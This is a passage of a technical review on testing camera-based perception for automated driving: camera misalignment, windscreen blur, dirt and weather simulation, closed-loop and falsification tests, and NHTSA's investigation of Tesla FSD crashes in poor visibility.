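Tilting a bracket usually also moves the lens a little, but this causes only a tiny parallax (the shift of near objects relative to distant ones). If the bracket pivots 5 cm from the lens, a 2-degree tilt moves the lens 1.7 mm, which shifts a sign 10 m away by about 0.3 pixels against the distant background. Parallax matters much more when a manufacturer mounts the same camera in a different place on another car.

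The shift t_x only approximates the effect of a camera pointing in the wrong direction. In the example camera, pointing 2 degrees to the side moves an object in the centre of the picture by 58 pixels but one near the left or right edge by 76 to 79, because the sensor is flat. Lens distortion also changes these figures, since a wide-angle lens squeezes the edges of the scene together. Lens distortion doesn't affect roll if it is the same in all directions around the centre. A tester who has the camera's calibration data can remove the distortion, apply the correct formula for a turned camera and then put the distortion back.

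In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much a picture-based test can differ from real photographs. They printed patches designed to make a classifier misread an object and stuck them on seven objects, including a stop sign. They took about 305 images per object from different positions and recorded how often the patch worked. They then tried to predict the result with two methods. The first warped a flat image of the patch and pasted it into a picture. The second reconstructed the scene in three dimensions from photographs, attached the patch to the object's surface and rendered the view from each camera position.

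| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Warped patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
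| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The warped patch fooled the classifier in 60% of cases from close up and at a steep angle, while the real patch almost never did. Yuan and Zhang explain that warping can preserve the patch's front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses when a camera views it from the side.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between the reconstructed scenes and the photographs. That figure compares only the overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Beyond 3 m, the reconstruction overestimated the patch's success by about 15 and 17 percentage points, and the simple warp came closer in both cases. They therefore limit their later experiments to shorter distances, where the agreement is better. The stop-sign claim starts at 10 m, so a manufacturer would have to check such a reconstruction again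 at 10 to 60 m before using it.

### Changes inside the camera

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) sort the causes of degraded images into manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. For each cause, they note whether it changes the brightness of pixels, their position, the frame rate or the number of dropped frames. They leave out causes that affect only the frame rate or dropped frames, because these don't alter the content of an image. That is reasonable for a detector that looks at single images, but a tracker relies on regular frames, so tests of the whole perception component should include those causes.

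For a search, it also matters whether the picture changes smoothly, jumps, or depends on earlier frames.

A rolling-shutter sensor reads the picture row by row. If reading all 1,080 rows takes 20 milliseconds and the car is turning at 30 degrees a second, the scene moves 17 pixels sideways between the first row and the last. It moves 2 pixels between the top and bottom of a stop sign 10 m away, so the sign leans slightly. The lean grows smoothly, in proportion to the turning speed, so a tester can add turning speed to the search as another parameter. Vibration is harder to describe because it bends straight edges into waves.

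A camera with automatic exposure uses the brightness of earlier frames to set the exposure of the next one, so a query has to specify the preceding frames as well as the current scene. If a car leaves a tunnel into light 16 times as bright, and its camera can at most halve its exposure from one frame to the next, four frames come out too bright. At 30 frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels 1.9 m in that time. Camera angle also affects exposure, because a camera that points slightly upwards records more sky and may darken the whole picture, which does not happen when a stored picture is shifted.

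High-dynamic-range cameras combine a short exposure with a long one to show both a bright sky and a dark road. If the software switches between exposures at a fixed brightness, a pixel's value can jump when it crosses that threshold. Blending the exposures gradually avoids the jump. Motion between exposures can also give objects a double edge. When the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a sign 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side moves about 7 pixels between exposures taken 10 milliseconds apart.

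Image compression produces many small jumps. JPEG, the common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the strength of the patterns in each block. If the rounding step is 10, a strength of 14.9 becomes 10 and one of 15.1 becomes 20. Video compression also stores most frames as differences from other frames, so an error in one frame can carry over into the next. The tester should check which format the vehicle uses, because a car may send uncompressed pictures to its network while the test archive contains compressed ones. The search would then explore jumps that never occur on the road.

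### Blur from the windscreen

Each windscreen bends light slightly differently. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (Wolf, Braun and Ulrich, 2024) explains that this has started to matter because carmakers now use telephoto cameras to recognise distant objects. With standard car cameras, the blur from the windscreen was always narrower than a pixel. Telephoto cameras have a much higher resolution per degree of the scene, so the blur spreads over several pixels. A network trained on pictures from a few test cars may therefore perform differently behind the windscreens of production cars.

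Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, describe a windscreen's blur with three numbers. Light from a distant point should reach the lens as a flat wave, but uneven glass advances some parts of the wave and delays others. One number measures defocus. The other two measure astigmatism, which blurs a point more in one direction than in another. Together they give the delay W at each position in the lens opening, and the blur of a single point of light is

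blur = |Fourier transform of [A × exp(2πi × W/λ)]|²

Here A is 1 inside the opening and 0 outside it, and λ is the wavelength of the light. Applying this blur to every point of a sharp picture gives the picture a camera takes behind the windscreen. Small changes in the three numbers cause small changes in the blur, so a method like DIRECT suits this blur much better than most changes a real camera undergoes.

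Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor checked the formula on a sample windscreen. They measured the windscreen's effect on the light wave, photographed a test target through it, and found that the calculated and measured sharpness agreed well enough. This result supports the formula, but a test of one sample can't show how much windscreens vary.

They then tested two networks with simulated windscreens. HRNet labels every pixel of a street scene, while a network from Volkswagen's software company, CARIAD, performs several tasks, including traffic-sign detection. Defocus did more harm than astigmatism. As the blur grew, HRNet's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so a confidence score is a poor warning of a bad windscreen. They also cite an earlier study in which windscreen blur reduced traffic-sign classification accuracy by up to ten percent.

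Suppliers often specify windscreens for cameras by how much contrast remains in a pattern of stripes two pixels wide. Results published by Wolf and colleagues in 2024 cast doubt on this practice. They added simulated blur to driving pictures recorded without a windscreen and compared the stripe measure with a network's performance on those pictures. They used a rank correlation that is close to 0 if two quantities are unrelated and approaches 1 if one determines the other. It was 0.54 for the stripe measure and 0.75 for the Strehl ratio, which takes stripes of all widths into account and compares the result with that of a perfect lens.

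The stripe measure fails when the blur is strong. Contrast can then vanish at one stripe width and return at a finer one, so two windscreens with the same rating can affect the network quite differently. A supplier's certificate based on that rating is weak evidence for a claim about detection.

The network performed best at the average blur of its training pictures and slightly worse on perfectly sharp ones, so a clearer windscreen can slightly reduce its performance. A tester should therefore centre the parameter range on the blur in the training data and search on both sides of it. The limits of the range should come from factory measurements. Wolf and colleagues drew each of the three numbers uniformly from −1 to 1 wavelength and acknowledge that this may not reflect production. They also mention ageing, heating and stone chips, which can change a windscreen after the car is sold.

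An ordinary blur filter cannot replace this kind of test. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) compares blur shapes taken from optics with disk-shaped blur of matched image quality. The performance of many ImageNet classifiers varied with the blur shape. Training on the optical shapes also improved performance on other corruptions, by 6.8% on average.

### Dirt, scratches and failing parts

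Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed how each part of a camera can fail, from the lens to the image processor. They simulated these failures in 130 settings and ran six car detectors on the altered KITTI images. They overlaid the images with 16 scratch patterns, 36 dirt patterns and five rain patterns. The table shows average precision for 2D bounding boxes, and "worst" refers to the most harmful pattern.

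| Detector | Clean | Scratches, average / worst | Dirt, average / worst | Rain, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 87% | 83% / 68% | 86% / 78% | 71% / 38% |
| SqueezeDet | 86% | 83% / 69% | 84% / 74% | 67% / 33% |
| SqueezeDet+ | 89% | 87% / 72% | 88% / 78% | 74% / 41% |
| ResNet50 | 88% | 82% / 60% | 86% / 78% | 67% / 21% |
| DSGN, two cameras | 90% | 89% / 87% | 90% / 88% | 87% / 81% |
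| Disp R-CNN, two cameras | 90% | 89% / 81% | 90% / 89% | 84% / 71% |

Under rain, ResNet50 averaged 67%, but one of only five patterns reduced it to 21%. A search over the positions and sizes of the drops might well find a worse pattern. The two detectors that use a pair of cameras appear much more robust, but Ceccarelli and Secci damaged the pictures from only one camera of each pair, whereas real rain usually falls on both.

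Measuring precision only in the picture can also miss a serious loss of precision in three dimensions. When Ceccarelli and Secci added colour fringes to one camera's pictures, as a lens without colour correction would, DSGN's precision fell from 90% to 58% for boxes in the picture and from 71% to 1% for boxes in three dimensions. Stereo detectors such as DSGN calculate distance from the small offset between the two cameras' pictures. With cameras 50 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 50 m away has an offset of 10 pixels, and an error of one pixel puts it at 45 or 56 m. A requirement that covers only the class and the box in the picture would not limit such errors in distance.

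Other defects had surprisingly little effect. Five hundred dead pixels lowered the detectors' scores by at most 4 percentage points, and a black vertical line through the image even raised Disp R-CNN's 3D precision from 58% to 63%.

These figures come from software overlays. A real drop acts as a small lens, showing a shrunken, upside-down view of the scene that changes as the car moves, whereas an overlay looks the same in front of any scene. The experiment also doesn't measure how often each defect occurs. Ceccarelli and Secci had intended to rate the risk of each failure but found no reference data to base the ratings on. A manufacturer would have to get the frequencies from repair records or fleet monitoring.

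### Fog, drops, snow and low sun

Uniform fog is the easiest weather to describe. It weakens the light from an object and adds grey light of its own. For an object at distance d, the recorded brightness is approximately

I = J × e^(−3d/V) + A × (1 − e^(−3d/V))

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 m, a stop sign keeps 74% of its contrast at 10 m and 17% at 60 m. Both parameters act smoothly, so a search over V and A is practical. It needs the distance of every object in the picture, though, and it ignores drifting patches of fog and the glow around headlights.

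Raindrops on the glass quickly require too many parameters to search. If each drop needs two numbers for its position, one for its size and one for its shape, then 50 drops need 200 parameters. DIRECT would use 400 queries to try one step in each direction along every parameter, and dividing the search space once along every parameter would create about 10^95 boxes. The drops also stay in place from frame to frame until the wiper removes them, which changes the picture abruptly.

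Snow and spray are harder to simulate, because a few parameters applied to a dry, clear image can't specify what the camera would have recorded. Thousands of flakes fall between the camera and the scene, and each leaves a streak whose length depends on the car's speed and the exposure time. Settled snow hides lane markings and kerbs and can cover half a sign. The spray behind a lorry is turbulent and constantly changes shape.

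Two angles describe the direction of low sun, but the glare can start or stop suddenly as the sun passes the edge of a building. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated lens flare at random positions and angles, FastBox's precision fell from 87% to 60% and SqueezeDet+'s from 89% to 57%. Where the sun drives pixels to their maximum value, darkening the stored picture only turns white into grey and can't recover lost detail, such as the letters on a sign.

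### Does simulated weather predict real losses?

Recording in bad weather is slow and expensive, so researchers often use corruption benchmarks instead, such as RoboBEV for bird's-eye-view detectors. Wang and colleagues point out that these benchmarks mainly measure average robustness, because they draw their changes at random. BEVDet's disputed score of zero would be an extreme example of what they can miss. Even the average is useful only if the simulated weather resembles real weather.

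Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the networks on Cityscapes, a standard dataset of such scenes. One test added 15 software corruptions to Cityscapes pictures, each at the middle of five strengths. The other used ACDC, a collection of real photographs of similar regions and scenes taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. For each pair of conditions, they calculated the Pearson correlation across networks, which is 1 if the networks' scores in one test rise in a straight line with their scores in the other, and 0 if there is no such relationship. The last column of the table gives the square of this correlation.

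| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that software corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, but warn that this doesn't hold for every kind of corruption. The evidence supports their conclusion for comparisons under a mixture of conditions. Each network's score under its worst corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did.

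A safety case usually has to state how often a particular detector fails in a particular kind of weather, and a correlation between simulated and real scores across networks doesn't provide that. If three networks score 60%, 50% and 40% in simulated fog and 30%, 20% and 10% in real fog, the correlation is 1, yet the simulation overstates every score by 30 percentage points.

Some of the correlation probably arises because a network that is better at recognising roads and cars in clear weather tends to do better in both tests, even if the simulation has little in common with real weather. The correlations use each network's score rather than its drop in score from clear pictures, so they do not separate the effect of general quality from that of realistic simulation. Simulated frost predicted scores in real fog much better than simulated fog did, which is hard to explain if the correlations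 measure physical realism.

The weak results may be due to unrealistic corruptions, so better simulations might do better. The standard fog corruption spreads a cloudy pattern over the picture regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it's an odd way to simulate night. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about simulated raindrops like those of Ceccarelli and Secci.

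*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same comparison and argues for using software corruptions instead of recording real ones. It uses the same two datasets and corruption strength, so it isn't independent confirmation. A manufacturer whose operational design domain includes fog or night would be unwise to follow that advice, given the figures for those conditions.

### Four ways the smoothness assumption fails

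A search that relies on smooth changes can fail in four ways when tests use real cameras and real weather, and the tester needs a different response to each.

A small set of parameters cannot describe some changes, such as lying snow or spray. The search then has no range to explore, and the most direct evidence comes from real recordings. The earlier bound for random sampling applies to these recordings only if the images are independent. 3,000 frames from one snowy drive are not independent because they share the same road, camera and snowfall, and they may provide little more evidence than a handful of separate observations.

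In other cases the parameters exist, but a small change in them can make the effect jump. Compression, wipers and exposure switches cause such jumps, as do a detector's thresholds and box-merging rules. A tester can still search for counterexamples but can't rely on observed slopes. If the camera has a few known modes, the tester can search each mode separately and add queries just before and after each switch.

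A change may also be smooth but have too many parameters, as with 50 drops on a windscreen. Whole-camera tests have the same difficulty. Shahbeigi and colleagues give each of 22 causes of degradation two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high". After they remove impossible combinations within each of their five groups, 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations remain, 252 in total. Combining the groups would give about 81 million. Testing only within groups is manageable, but it misses combinations such as a scratched lens in glaring light, because scratches and sensor saturation belong to different groups. Random sampling across all the groups can include such pairs.

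Finally, the change may destroy the information a detector needs. If a stop sign differs from its background by half the brightness range, then at 60 m, in fog with a visibility of 20 m, the difference shrinks to less than a fiftieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit picture. Opaque mud and overexposure can have the same result. A missed sign in such a picture is not evidence about the detector's quality. Either the vehicle has to detect that it can't see and then slow down or hand over control, or the manufacturer has to exclude such conditions from the operational design domain.

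A tester can recognise this case by simulating the scene twice, once with the sign and once without. If the two pictures are identical apart from sensor noise, no detector could tell them apart. A poor detection score alone does not show that the information has gone. When Ceccarelli and Secci blurred their pictures by averaging over 10-by-10-pixel squares, every detector's precision fell below 60%, although a person could still see the cars.

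### Searching over a model of the weather

Black-box search can go beyond rotations and shifts to other parameters, such as the three numbers that describe a windscreen or the visibility and brightness of fog. Where no formula exists, a neural network trained on real photographs might be able to turn a clear picture and a short list of numbers into the same scene in rain or snow. DIRECT could then search over those numbers.

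Searching over the settings of a weather model is the best answer to the objection that weather has too many parameters or none at all, but it tests the detector and the weather model together. Suppose a rain model is realistic for 99% of its settings and produces strange patterns for the other 1%. Random tests would rarely use those settings. A search for the worst case would concentrate on them if the patterns confused the detector, and the tester would report failures that real rain cannot cause. It is more dangerous for the model to leave out a real effect. If it omits the glow of headlights in fog, for example, the search cannot find failures caused by that glow.

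To validate a weather model, a tester would begin with photographs of the same scene in clear air and in weather that instruments have measured. The tester runs the model on the clear photograph and the measured values, then compares the detector's scores on each simulated picture and its real counterpart. A realistic appearance is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the ACDC comparison, simulated snow looked different from real snow and still gave the highest correlation. The windscreen model has passed a sharpness check on one sample, which is a good start but doesn't compare the network's output on real and simulated pictures. Yuan and Zhang did compare network outputs, but they report only average rates, which don't show the errors at longer distances.

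The matched photographs should include some from places, days and cameras not used to build the model. They should also cover the distances in the claim, because a fog model that works at 10 m may fail at 60 m, where most of the contrast is lost.

The next check is to reproduce counterexamples physically, for instance in a chamber with artificial fog or with a spray nozzle in front of the camera. If the tester picks 20 counterexamples at random and the detector also fails on 18 of them in physical tests, then at least 72% of all counterexamples from that search would reproduce physically, with 95% confidence.

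That check can't reveal failures the model can't produce. To find those, the tester has to start from real failures and see whether the model reproduces them. If a detector misses the sign in 12% of real photographs at a visibility of 80 m but in only 3% of simulated ones, a search within the model will probably overlook failures that occur on the road.

The pass criterion should allow for the remaining difference between real and simulated scores. If the scores differ by up to 0.1 in the matched photographs and the detector needs a score of 0.5 to report a sign, the lowest score in the search should stay above 0.6. Even this margin may be too small, because a finite set of photographs may not include the largest difference, just as an observed slope can be smaller than the Lipschitz constant. The tester should therefore take more matched photographs in the conditions where the search found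 its lowest scores.

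## Driving tests in simulation and incidents on the road

Missing a stop sign in one image is dangerous only if the car then fails to stop. Whether it stops depends on how long the miss lasts, how fast the car is travelling, and how the tracker, the planner and any human driver respond. Component-level tests on stored images leave out all of these factors. Closed-loop tests include them because the perception output affects how the vehicle moves, which changes the images that follow.

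### One missed frame and a hundred

The car in the stop-sign example travels at 50 km/h and takes 108 images between 60 m and 10 m from the sign. Suppose the sign stands at the stop line, and the car brakes as soon as it detects the sign.

| Distance at first detection | Images missed since 60 m | Braking needed to stop at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 1.6 m/s² |
| 40 m | 43 | 2.4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 86 | 4.8 m/s² |
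| 10 m | 108 | 9.6 m/s² |

A single miss at 40 m makes almost no difference, because the tracker either keeps tracking the sign through the missed frame or confirms it a few frames later. But if the detector misses the sign in all 108 images, the car can't stop in time. Even with hard dry-road braking at 8 m/s², it would pass the sign at about 21 km/h.

A detector that misses 5% of images can miss scattered images of every sign, in which case the car always stops, or every image of one sign in 20, in which case the car drives past that sign. A bent bracket tends to produce the second pattern, so a tester who finds a counterexample at 1.4 degrees should apply the same angle to every image of the approach.

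Feedback can also shrink or enlarge an error, and stored images cannot reproduce either effect. If a lane-keeping system steers slightly left because of one bad image, the next image shows the lane further to the right, and the system may steer back. But if the new view is unlike anything in its training data, the next steering command may be worse.

### 32 image changes in two simulators

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) applied 32 kinds of image change to two driver-assistance systems in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. SegFormer, a vision transformer, labels every pixel of a stored street scene. DAVE-2, a small convolutional network, turns each camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove on ten roads in each of two simulators. The Udacity simulator models tyre friction, while Donkey Car simulates a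 1:16-scale car with simpler physics.

Each change had five strengths, each tested on ten roads, which gives 50 drives per change in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. Without any change, DAVE-2 completed all ten roads in both simulators. The table shows a selection of the results. SegFormer's score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and was 0.66 on unaltered images.

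| Change | SegFormer's average score | Failed drives of 50, Udacity | Failed drives of 50, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 2 | 0 |
| False colours | 0.50 | 38 | 9 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 23 | 5 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 35 | 2 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 5 | 24 |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale | Not tested | 15 | 27 |
| Shift | Not tested | 40 | 18 |

Across all the changes, DAVE-2 failed in 426 of 1,650 drives in Udacity and 244 of 1,650 in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues state that all the changes expose failures at both levels, but the zigzag lines caused no failed drives and did not change SegFormer's score.

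The results at the two levels hardly agree. Impulse noise lowered SegFormer's score as much as any other change but caused only two failed drives. Snow barely affected the score, yet DAVE-2 failed in 35 of 50 drives in Udacity. Across the changes tested at both levels, the rank correlation between SegFormer's score and DAVE-2's success rate is about 0 in Udacity and −0.3 in Donkey Car. The correlation between the two simulators is higher, at about 0.6.

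This is weaker evidence against component tests than it looks, because no model was tested at both levels. SegFormer and DAVE-2 differ in design, task and training images, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A fair comparison would test one perception component on stored images and then use the same component to steer a car.

The driving tests also distinguish failures that an accuracy score combines, such as leaving the road, which may kill someone, and driving too slowly to finish in time, which is only a nuisance on an empty test track. In Udacity, the car left the road in 315 of the 426 failed drives and ran out of time in the other 111. In Donkey Car with stronger colours, all 27 failures were timeouts.

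Scale and shift, which are part of the stop-sign claim, were among the most harmful changes. But Lambertenghi and colleagues set the maximum strength just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene, and that maximum is probably far above 3%. They excluded rotation because large angles turn the road upside down, but a 2-degree rotation does not. They also left scale and shift out of the SegFormer test because the correct labels would have to move with the image. Software can move the labels with the same equations as the pixels, so a later study could include both small rotations and a SegFormer test of scale and shift.

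### Perception errors with good scores

A detector's score can also be high when the car crashes. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such cases. They skipped the camera images and altered the list of objects that the planner receives. Their search solves

maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r(τ) < 0

Here y is the true traffic during a drive, ŷ is the traffic reported to the planner, and m is a perception score that equals 1 when the two match. The resulting drive is τ, and r measures how well the car follows a driving rule, for example by its closest distance to another vehicle. A negative r means the car broke the rule.

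The search starts by deleting one vehicle from the planner's input for the whole drive. If the car then crashes, the search shortens the period when the vehicle is missing, by repeated halving, until it is barely long enough to cause the crash. Finally, it restores random parts of the missing track, with small errors in position and direction, and keeps each change that raises the perception score while still causing a crash. The search does not need access to the planner's internals.

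Sadeghi and colleagues ran the search in CARLA, a driving simulator, in scenarios such as overtaking and turning left across traffic. For both planners they tested, they found perception errors that caused failures even though perception scored very highly. These errors were isolated among the planner's possible inputs. If slightly different errors are harmless, random samples of typical perception errors will rarely include a dangerous one.

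An average score can hide such an error because it ignores when the misses happen. Suppose a detector follows five cars for 20 seconds and misses one of them for two seconds in total. It has detected the cars 98% of the time, whether the misses are scattered or continuous. The tracker in Sadeghi and colleagues' tests would bridge scattered misses, but it deletes an object after one second without a detection, and the planner would then drive as if the car were not there. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore added a second score, which gives half its weight to the longest continuous miss. If the two-second miss in the example is continuous, it covers 10% of that car's track.

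### Injecting errors at a junction

Sadeghi and colleagues looked for the smallest harmful error. Error injection instead means applying the same kinds of error many times and counting the crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car has to cross a street at a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 drives with ordinary sensor errors and 9,661 with an extra error inserted between perception and control.

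The table shows how much each error raised the odds of a collision (the number of drives with a collision divided by the number without one).

| Injected error | Odds compared with no injected error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A real car is missing | 5.20 times | 3.91–6.88 |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.92 times | 3.69–6.54 |
| Positions are rotated | 2.52 times | 1.94–3.27 |
| A car that does not exist appears | 2.23 times | 1.53–3.17 |
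| Information arrives late | 1.81 times | 1.11–2.81 |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 times | 0.68–2.74 |

For all errors together, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in drives with injected errors as in ordinary drives. The reported figures imply that the car collided in about 3.9% of drives with injected errors and 1.3% of ordinary drives.

The effect of an error on the odds of a collision depended less on its size than on its relation to the traffic. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, while the same rotation to the left had no detectable effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no detectable difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. When the injected error affected the third car in the line, the odds fell to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these patterns to the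 layout and timing of this junction, so the ratios do not carry over to other roads. The controller is also simplified, in that it looks for a gap in traffic and aims for its centre.

The study provides evidence on the effect of an error's duration. Its published odds are 2.34 times normal for intermittent errors and 3.86 times normal for permanent ones, but these figures understate the effect. In intermittent drives, the software set the error on or off about every 14.5 milliseconds. In permanent drives, it did this only once, at the start, so the error lasted for the whole drive or never occurred.

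The software used five probabilities between 1% and 50% equally often, so only about 18% of the "permanent" drives contained an injected error. If the other 82% were as safe as ordinary drives, the car collided in about 20% of the drives that contained one. It collided in about 3% of the drives with intermittent errors, although these errors were active for the same share of the time on average.

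A similar calculation casts doubt on Nascimento and colleagues' finding that permanent errors brought the car an average of 1.73 m closer to other vehicles, from a normal minimum distance of 8.62 m. If only 18% of the drives contained an error, those drives would have had to be about 9.5 m closer to produce that average, which is impossible because it exceeds the normal distance. Something other than the errors must have differed between the two sets of drives, perhaps the timing of the control software. The collision counts look more reliable, because the odds of a collision stayed near normal when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%.

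### Searching over whole drives

Error injection tries errors the tester chose in advance, while falsification of a whole driving system searches for the most dangerous drive. The tester defines a scenario with adjustable parameters and a requirement that software can check. For example, the car follows another vehicle that suddenly brakes. The parameters are the initial gap, the braking strength and the camera's roll, and the requirement is that the car always stays at least 2 m behind.

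Each simulated drive receives a score for how nearly it breaks the requirement:

ρ = min over time t of [d(t) − 2]

where d(t) is the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres. If the smallest distances in three drives are 9, 3 and 1.5 m, the scores are 7, 1 and −0.5. The third drive is a counterexample, and the second tells the search that it is close to one. The score, which engineers call robustness, does the same job as the margin loss in an image search.

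It also has the same weakness. If a slightly larger roll pushes the vehicle ahead below the detection threshold, the car may brake a second later and the score may drop abruptly. Each query also takes far longer. At real-time speed, 2,000 drives of 20 seconds take 11 hours, while a fast image classifier handles 2,000 pictures in seconds.

In 2017, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia used compositional falsification to narrow the search, and tried it on an automatic braking system. Their method first simulates each scenario twice, once with perception that is always right and once with perception that is always wrong. The outcome may be the same in both. For example, missing a stop sign makes no difference if a queue makes the car stop anyway, or if the car starts 5 m from the line at 50 km/h and would pass the sign even with perfect perception. The method then takes only the scenarios where the two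 outcomes differ and searches them for images that the network gets wrong.

This saves many image searches, but perception that is always wrong is not necessarily the worst case. A sign that the detector finds late may make the car brake harder than one it never finds, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind. Some perception errors made collisions rarer at the junction in Nascimento and colleagues' study.

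*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to reduce the computation needed for each simulated drive. The test input is an environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles, and the simulator produces the camera images. The search changes one part of the environment at a time and recomputes only the affected part of the drive. For example, if the search changes an obstacle 80 m down the road that the car can only see from 50 m away, the first 30 m of the drive stay the same.

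The search builds a tree of environments and drives, using algorithms that help robots plan a path through obstacles. It treats the controller as a black box, and it can use a score for how close a drive came to failure but does not need one. Elimelech and colleagues report that it outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car that uses a neural network to avoid obstacles.

They also argue that testing a network in isolation is inadequate when the requirement concerns the whole system. This is true of requirements such as a minimum distance. But the results of a simulated drive are only as reliable as the simulated images, and a whole-system search that finds no counterexample is as inconclusive as a component-level search that finds none. With only a few thousand drives, a whole-system search will also explore far fewer camera angles than a component-level search can.

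### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

Deployed cars face real weather and drivers rather than simulated ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is examining poor-visibility crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). FSD steers, brakes and accelerates using only camera images, and the driver must supervise it.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, on 17 October 2024. The evaluation cites four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

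On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closes the first stage of the agency's investigation, reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has developed an update to the software that recognises poor visibility. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

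The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. A search for missed objects in altered images would not test for this failure.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the software takes to recognise that its view is obscured, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Tesla's answers could be compared with the distance a car needs to stop. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 64 m, plus about 42 m if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, so an alert 50 m from an obstacle would come too late for the car to stop before reaching it.

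Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, moved the deadline for eight questions, including the one about the details of each crash, to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as continuing after a crash on 13 October. NHTSA's published record up to August contains no finding that the software is defective and no recall request.

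### Nine crashes and an unknown mileage

The nine crashes show that these failures happen on public roads, with drivers who may not realise that the software's perception has degraded. A corruption benchmark or a simulator with an invented driver could not establish this. Crashes can also reveal combinations of conditions that no tester thought to include, such as glare, dust and a vehicle ahead.

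The nine crashes do not show how often the failures happen. If FSD had driven 50 million miles in glare, fog and dust, nine crashes would mean one every 5.6 million miles. If it had driven 500 million, the rate would be a tenth of that. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The answer would give FSD's total mileage but not its mileage in poor visibility, which is needed to calculate the rate. A comparison with human drivers would also need their crashes and mileage in the same conditions.

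The count of nine may also be too low. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. Reports can also arrive months late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the agency on 27 June 2024. The record also omits perception failures that drivers corrected by braking in time, because there was no crash to report.

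Outsiders see even less because some records are confidential or redacted. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) recorded that one of Tesla's answers was entirely confidential, with no public version. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same problem with redacted federal crash records. It can also be unclear whether the software was driving. After the October crash, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

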